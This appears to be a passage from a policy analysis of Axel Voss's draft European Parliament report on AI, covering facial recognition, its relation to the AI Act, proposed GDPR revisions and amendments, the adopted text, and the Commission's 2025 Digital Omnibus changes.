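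Negotiators removed the endorsement of facial recognition and the list of beneficial uses. The new paragraph 87 says that collecting biometric data with AI could be damaging or beneficial, and paragraph 271 calls for human oversight and a way to challenge decisions. Pingen (2022), in *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI*, emphasised the text's warnings about surveillance, but MEPs did not repeat October's call for a ban. In effect, they left the question for later, as Ansip had asked in February.

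The AI Act of 2024 bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, including searches for victims and for suspects of serious crimes. On this point the final law is closer to Voss's draft than to the October resolution.

### What rights groups asked for

On 30 November 2021, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement on the AI Act. They wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, and bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition. They also wanted organisations using high-risk AI to have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and publish information about it, and people affected to have rights to an explanation and a remedy.

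Voss's draft conflicted with the statement most directly on facial recognition. The business-to-business exclusion and the weight he gave to trade secrets would have made the other demands harder to meet. The draft and the statement overlapped somewhat on compensation, since strict liability would help people who suffered harm. But the organisations were writing about the proposed law, not the AIDA report. The same is true of the remarks by Fair Trials and the European Data Protection Supervisor in March 2022.

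The Left brought arguments from rights groups into the AIDA negotiations. In Amendment 853, it cited Access Now to argue that a risk-based law did not adequately protect human rights, and asked for a rights assessment before any system reached the market. It also wanted to cite a Human Rights Watch report on the AI Act (21) and an open letter from 179 signatories against biometric surveillance (22), but negotiators included neither reference.

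A proposal on children's rights was more successful. S&D members proposed that AI likely to affect children should meet the highest standards of safety and privacy (873), and their wording became paragraph 135 almost unchanged. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, later cited the report as a commitment to those rights.

### The link to the AI Act

The draft gives some support to the accusation, reported by Bertuzzi, that Voss was trying to link the report to the AI Act. Voss wrote about issues that were about to be negotiated in the law, including its definition of AI, its high-risk category and its supervisory board. In paragraph 114 he wanted to revisit a requirement that training data be "complete and free of errors", the wording of the Commission's proposal.

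Influencing legislation is a normal purpose of an own-initiative report, and the critics were trying to do it too. In Amendment 863, the S&D welcomed the AI Act and asked for stronger checks, and its members' proposals for an agency would have changed the Commission's plan. The better objection is that some of Voss's proposals, especially on facial recognition, would have reversed a position Parliament had only just taken.

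Voss replied that rules and innovation belonged together. In the explanatory statement, he described AI as a tool that could benefit society "with the right rules, safeguards and regulations", and argued that limiting strict rules to high-risk uses would leave room to innovate. In the final debate he told MEPs that "we have the opportunity to set global standards", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

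Part of this argument returned in November 2025, when the Commission proposed revising the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission wanted to postpone them because the technical standards were not ready. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The Commission also proposed that companies should no longer have to enter a system in a public register if it was used in a listed field but they had judged it not to be high-risk. They would still have to document their reasoning, but outsiders would find it harder to spot a mistake, which was also the weakness of self-regulation in Voss's paragraph 108.

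## Did the draft attack the GDPR?

Voss wanted to weaken parts of the GDPR, but most of the evidence is in the full draft and the EPP amendments. He complained that the law was unclear and that national authorities applied it differently, and many of his opponents agreed. He also argued that the law's basic principles did not suit AI and had to change, but he gave much less evidence for this, and Parliament did not adopt that position.

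### How the principles apply to old patient records

Suppose a hospital wants to use ten years of chest scans to train a model that detects lung cancer. Its doctors took the scans to diagnose and treat patients.

Under the GDPR's "purpose limitation" rule, an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them or for compatible purposes. Training a model is a new purpose, or "secondary use". The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if there are safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The hospital has a good case if its own researchers build the model and publish the results. Its case is weaker if a company plans to sell the model, because lawyers disagree about how much commercial development counts as research.

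"Data minimisation" means using only the data the purpose requires. The model needs the scans and the diagnoses, and perhaps each patient's age and smoking history, but not names and addresses. However, developers often can't tell in advance which details will be useful.

Health data also have extra protection. The hospital needs either the patients' explicit consent or one of several exceptions. The exception for research depends partly on national law, so what a hospital may do with the data could vary by country.

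### The complaints in the official draft

In paragraph 25, Voss blamed legal uncertainty in the health sector on the GDPR's additional legal steps, its time and purpose limits, and differences in how countries interpret it. He added that consent requirements hindered the reuse of medical data and led to "lengthy delays to scientific discoveries". The only source he linked, a 2021 report on the website of the Federation of European Academies of Medicine, was about international transfers of health data, which are a different problem from consent and purpose limits within the EU.

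In paragraph 59, Voss wrote that national authorities interpreted the GDPR in conflicting ways and gave poor guidance on "mixed data", which combine personal and non-personal information. He also wrote that autonomous AI systems were "at odds with" the GDPR's duties to inform people, and with purpose limitation, data minimisation and the restrictions on secondary use. Authorities can fix conflicting interpretations by agreeing on better guidance, but resolving a real conflict with the principles would require a new law.

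Voss also wrote, in paragraph 68, that a system can become biased if it has too little training data, "which can result from overly strict data protection provisions". This is plausible in one respect. A developer who wants to check whether a model treats ethnic groups equally needs to know people's ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. But the Commission's proposed AI Act already included a narrow provision letting developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

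In paragraph 92, Voss wrote that European developers "struggle with strict data protection rules" and faced a data challenge "that neither their US nor Chinese counterparts do". The comparison with China was out of date. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which has its own versions of purpose limitation and data minimisation, took effect on 1 November 2021, the day before the date on the official draft. Voss did not mention the law, though Chinese authorities may enforce it very differently.

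Voss defended privacy in other passages. He criticised private entities that sell highly sensitive data (paragraph 63) and was concerned about AI surveillance at work and in schools (73). The draft's data chapter is a single paragraph (122) on a common European data space and does not mention the GDPR. In the official draft, Voss therefore complained about the law several times but did not ask anyone to change it.

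### What the full draft added

In the full draft, Voss asked for a "limited revision" of the GDPR, in which lawmakers would replace some of its central ideas or interpret them differently. "Limited" is a poor description, because his examples include so much of the law's core: purpose limitation, data minimisation, restrictions on secondary use, informed consent, and the duties to inform people and keep records.

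Voss wanted to replace data minimisation with "data sovereignty", which would let users "make sovereign decisions about the use of their data". This would shift responsibility from organisations to individuals. Data minimisation requires a hospital to leave out details it does not need, even if no patient asks. If data sovereignty replaced it, patients would have to protect themselves by making good decisions, and they would need clear information and a real chance to refuse. Yet Voss also wanted to loosen or reinterpret the rules on information and consent, and he did not explain how this would fit with data sovereignty.

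He also wanted the law to state "unambiguously" that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, such as the freedom to conduct a business. Recital 4, in the GDPR's introductory text, already contains nearly the same statement, so the proposal was less radical than it sounds. But recitals only guide interpretation, so putting the statement in an article might have given companies a somewhat stronger argument in court.

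His other main target was the rules on sending data abroad. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transfers to the US, because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans' data well enough. Many companies then relied on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The court expected these companies to check whether the destination country's law would let the recipient keep that promise.

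Voss called these checks "mini-adequacy" assessments and argued that researchers and companies could not do them in practice. He also opposed requiring data to be encrypted and unreadable at every stage of processing outside the EU. His objection to the checks was reasonable for small companies, which are badly placed to assess American surveillance law. But dropping the checks would not remove the surveillance that had worried the court. Voss asked for a new EU-US system that "respects the requisite safeguards" but did not specify what those safeguards would be.

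### The EPP amendments

As he had promised, Voss tabled these proposals again as amendments. In the European Parliament's fourth batch, Amendment 973 repeats the paragraph on a "limited revision" almost word for word, and 974 repeats the one on absolute rights. Amendments 976 to 979 cover transfers abroad.

Seventeen EPP members signed Amendment 951, which described EU data governance as "highly uncoordinated", but only 12 signed 973. The same 12 signed 978, on the checks for transfers. Eva Maydell and Jörgen Warborn signed 951 but neither of the other two. They may have disagreed with Voss about the GDPR, but the list does not include their reasons.

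Amendment 837 is weaker evidence of an attack on the GDPR than Amendment 973, although its call for Parliament to "learn from GDPR flaws" sounds the most hostile. The only flaw it names is the law's "low-compliance rate", for which Voss and his 14 co-signatories gave no figure. Low compliance is as good an argument for stricter enforcement as for different rules. The signatories argued that checks by courts and regulators after the fact would "only scratch the surface", and recommended adding sandboxes, standards, certification and public-private partnerships.

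In Amendment 949, Warborn separately proposed that public bodies and public-private partnerships developing AI for the public good could use personal data unless people opted out, instead of asking for explicit consent. Warborn wrote as if the law always required consent, but consent is only one of the GDPR's six general legal grounds, and public bodies often rely on another. The proposal would have made more difference for sensitive data, such as the hospital's scans.

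### What the other groups wanted instead

In the January 2022 debate, where the groups disagreed about the GDPR's place alongside the AI Act, Voss said that MEPs should pay particular attention to data, according to Agence Europe. Damian Boeselager, who negotiated for the Greens, had tabled alternatives to several of Voss's proposals:

| Subject | Voss and EPP colleagues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | Replace or reinterpret them (973) | No matching proposal |
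| Uniform application | Make coordination between national authorities compulsory and allow fewer national exceptions (974) | Use the existing procedure faster and give authorities more technical expertise (970) |
| Anonymous data | Create a clear legal basis and a checklist (969) | Ask the European Data Protection Board for a checklist; re-identifying people without a legal ground is illegal (965) |
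| Transfers abroad | Drop the "mini-adequacy" checks (978) | Ask the board for more guidance on complying with the GDPR (972) |
| Privacy-protecting methods | Fund more research (971) | Fund more research (968) |

Boeselager evidently worked from Voss's text. Amendment 972 asks for guidance on "those mechanisms" without naming any, because the list is in the part of Voss's paragraph that the Greens left out. The Greens accepted that the law was unclear and unevenly applied, and even that existing guidance on anonymous data was "insufficient in practice", but they wanted to solve these problems without changing the GDPR's principles.

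The Greens and the S&D also attributed the shortage of data to dominant companies holding too much of it. Six Greens amendments and several from the S&D dealt with data access or market power. S&D members proposed compulsory access in some cases (947), and the Greens suggested that companies might have to open their technical interfaces (961). Voss preferred voluntary sharing, with subsidies or tax breaks as incentives (953).

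Voss's draft supports part of their argument. He wrote in paragraph 52 that large technology companies collected most of the data AI depended on, and in paragraph 58 that most non-personal data generated in the EU went unused. Solving these problems does not require weaker privacy rules. But better access to non-personal data, such as factory data, would not help the hospital, which needs patient data.

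Some critics wanted stricter rules. Four S&D members proposed that people should give informed consent before "any man-machine interaction", and that developers should delete people's data on request (869). The proposal would go well beyond the GDPR and would be hard to apply to everyday software such as a spam filter.

### Did the principles have to change?

Mangin interviewed Voss for *'AI Act', Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR* in April 2022, after the committee vote. Voss said that the GDPR forbids using personal data without a legal basis, while developers need "a lot of good data" to train their systems. He argued that uncertainty was driving developers out of the EU, but named no company that had left. He suggested reviewing the law "surgically" and complained that other groups dismissed him as someone who "doesn't like data protection".

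Voss also admitted that a revision would take years. He suggested that in the meantime sandboxes could "compensate for some of the restrictions of the GDPR" and developers could use synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). These are sensible stopgaps, but they suggest that developers had more options than his warnings about losing the race implied.

The references in both of Voss's drafts included a study that supports the opposite view, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020), which the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor wrote with Francesca Lagioia for Parliament's research service. They agreed that AI was in tension with purpose limitation and data minimisation, but argued that authorities could interpret both flexibly. For example, developers could sometimes satisfy data minimisation by making data harder to link to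 individuals instead of collecting less. They concluded that the GDPR needed no major changes to deal with AI, but warned that it left many questions without clear answers, which could create costs and needlessly hold back useful applications.

Academics were divided. Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that the GDPR's principles conflicted with large-scale data analysis, which is close to Voss's view. Michèle Finck and Asia Biega replied to that kind of argument in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They showed that some systems could work with much less data than they used, so the amount of data developers collect does not reliably indicate how much they need.

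In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that companies may be able to train AI models on personal data without asking for consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". This legal ground requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. Whether it applies depends on the case, so uncertainty remains, but existing law clearly does not rule out training on personal data.

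The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the case against the Privacy Shield, agrees with Voss that compliance is poor. In a survey it published in January 2024, 74% of data protection professionals said that an authority would find relevant violations at an average company. But noyb blames weak enforcement and wants authorities to act more often. The comments from noyb, the board and the academics were not about the AIDA draft.

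Voss therefore had a good case for clearer guidance and more consistent enforcement, but a weak one for replacing the principles, because he did not show that the law's existing flexibility was insufficient.

### What Parliament adopted

MEPs from the left and centre reportedly insisted on removing the calls to reform the GDPR. The European Parliament's *Relazione AIDA Intelligenza Artificiale* (2022), the text the committee adopted, shows how negotiators rewrote the complaints as well:

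| Passage in the draft or amendments | Voss's version | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 25, now 35 | The GDPR's requirements and differing interpretations delay health research | "Efficient and uniform application of the GDPR" would help overcome the delays |
| Paragraph 59, now 75 | Authorities disagree, and AI is at odds with the principles | Authorities should harmonise their interpretations |
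| Paragraph 68, now 93 | Strict data protection can contribute to bias | Too little data can contribute to bias |
| Paragraph 92, now 110 | Developers struggle with strict data protection rules | Developers lack data because the digital single market is incomplete |
| Amendment 837, now in 129 | The EU should learn from the GDPR's flaws | Regulators need to keep pace with technology; no mention of the GDPR |

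The health paragraph changed the most. Voss had treated the GDPR as a cause of the delays, but negotiators presented applying it better as part of the solution. They also added in paragraph 134 that AI developers "should guarantee full compliance with the rules on data protection". The same paragraph says that the right to privacy "must always be respected", a phrase from the S&D's Amendment 869.

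Much of what Voss wrote about access to data survived in some form. The European Parliament still said that developers often lacked enough high-quality data and faced limits on moving it across borders. It welcomed a European health data space, which would make records easier to use for research, and wanted as much non-personal data as possible to be available for training. It also asked for better guidance on mixed data and on techniques for removing identities from data, in response to uneven enforcement.

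### The changes the Commission proposed in 2025

The EU later dealt with the hospital's problem in a separate law, the European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025. It will let researchers and companies apply to use health records for purposes that include training algorithms. Patients will be able to opt out, which is close to what Warborn had suggested. Most of the rules on this secondary use apply from March 2029.

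On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed broader changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, the package that also included its revision of the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who had signed Amendment 973 as an MEP, presented the package as a Commission vice-president. The Commission wanted the law to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to remove them.

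Two other changes would affect the hospital. The Commission wanted to define scientific research so that it can include work with a commercial aim, which would make it easier to develop the cancer model with a company. It also wanted to specify that data are personal only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the people concerned. Coded scans might then be personal data for the hospital but not for a company without the key to the codes.

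The package has the same aim as Voss's proposals and eases some of the same rules, including those on secondary use and informing people. But it keeps purpose limitation and data minimisation as principles and does not replace either with data sovereignty. It is closer to the "surgical" review Voss described in 2022 than to the list in Amendment 973. However, the Commission went further than Voss on the definition of personal data, since he had only asked for a clearer line between personal and non-personal data (Amendment 967).

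noyb accused the Commission of undermining core principles of the GDPR. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported some of the simplification but urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they said would narrow the law's protection. The Commission can only propose such changes, and they need the agreement of both Parliament and the Council to become law.
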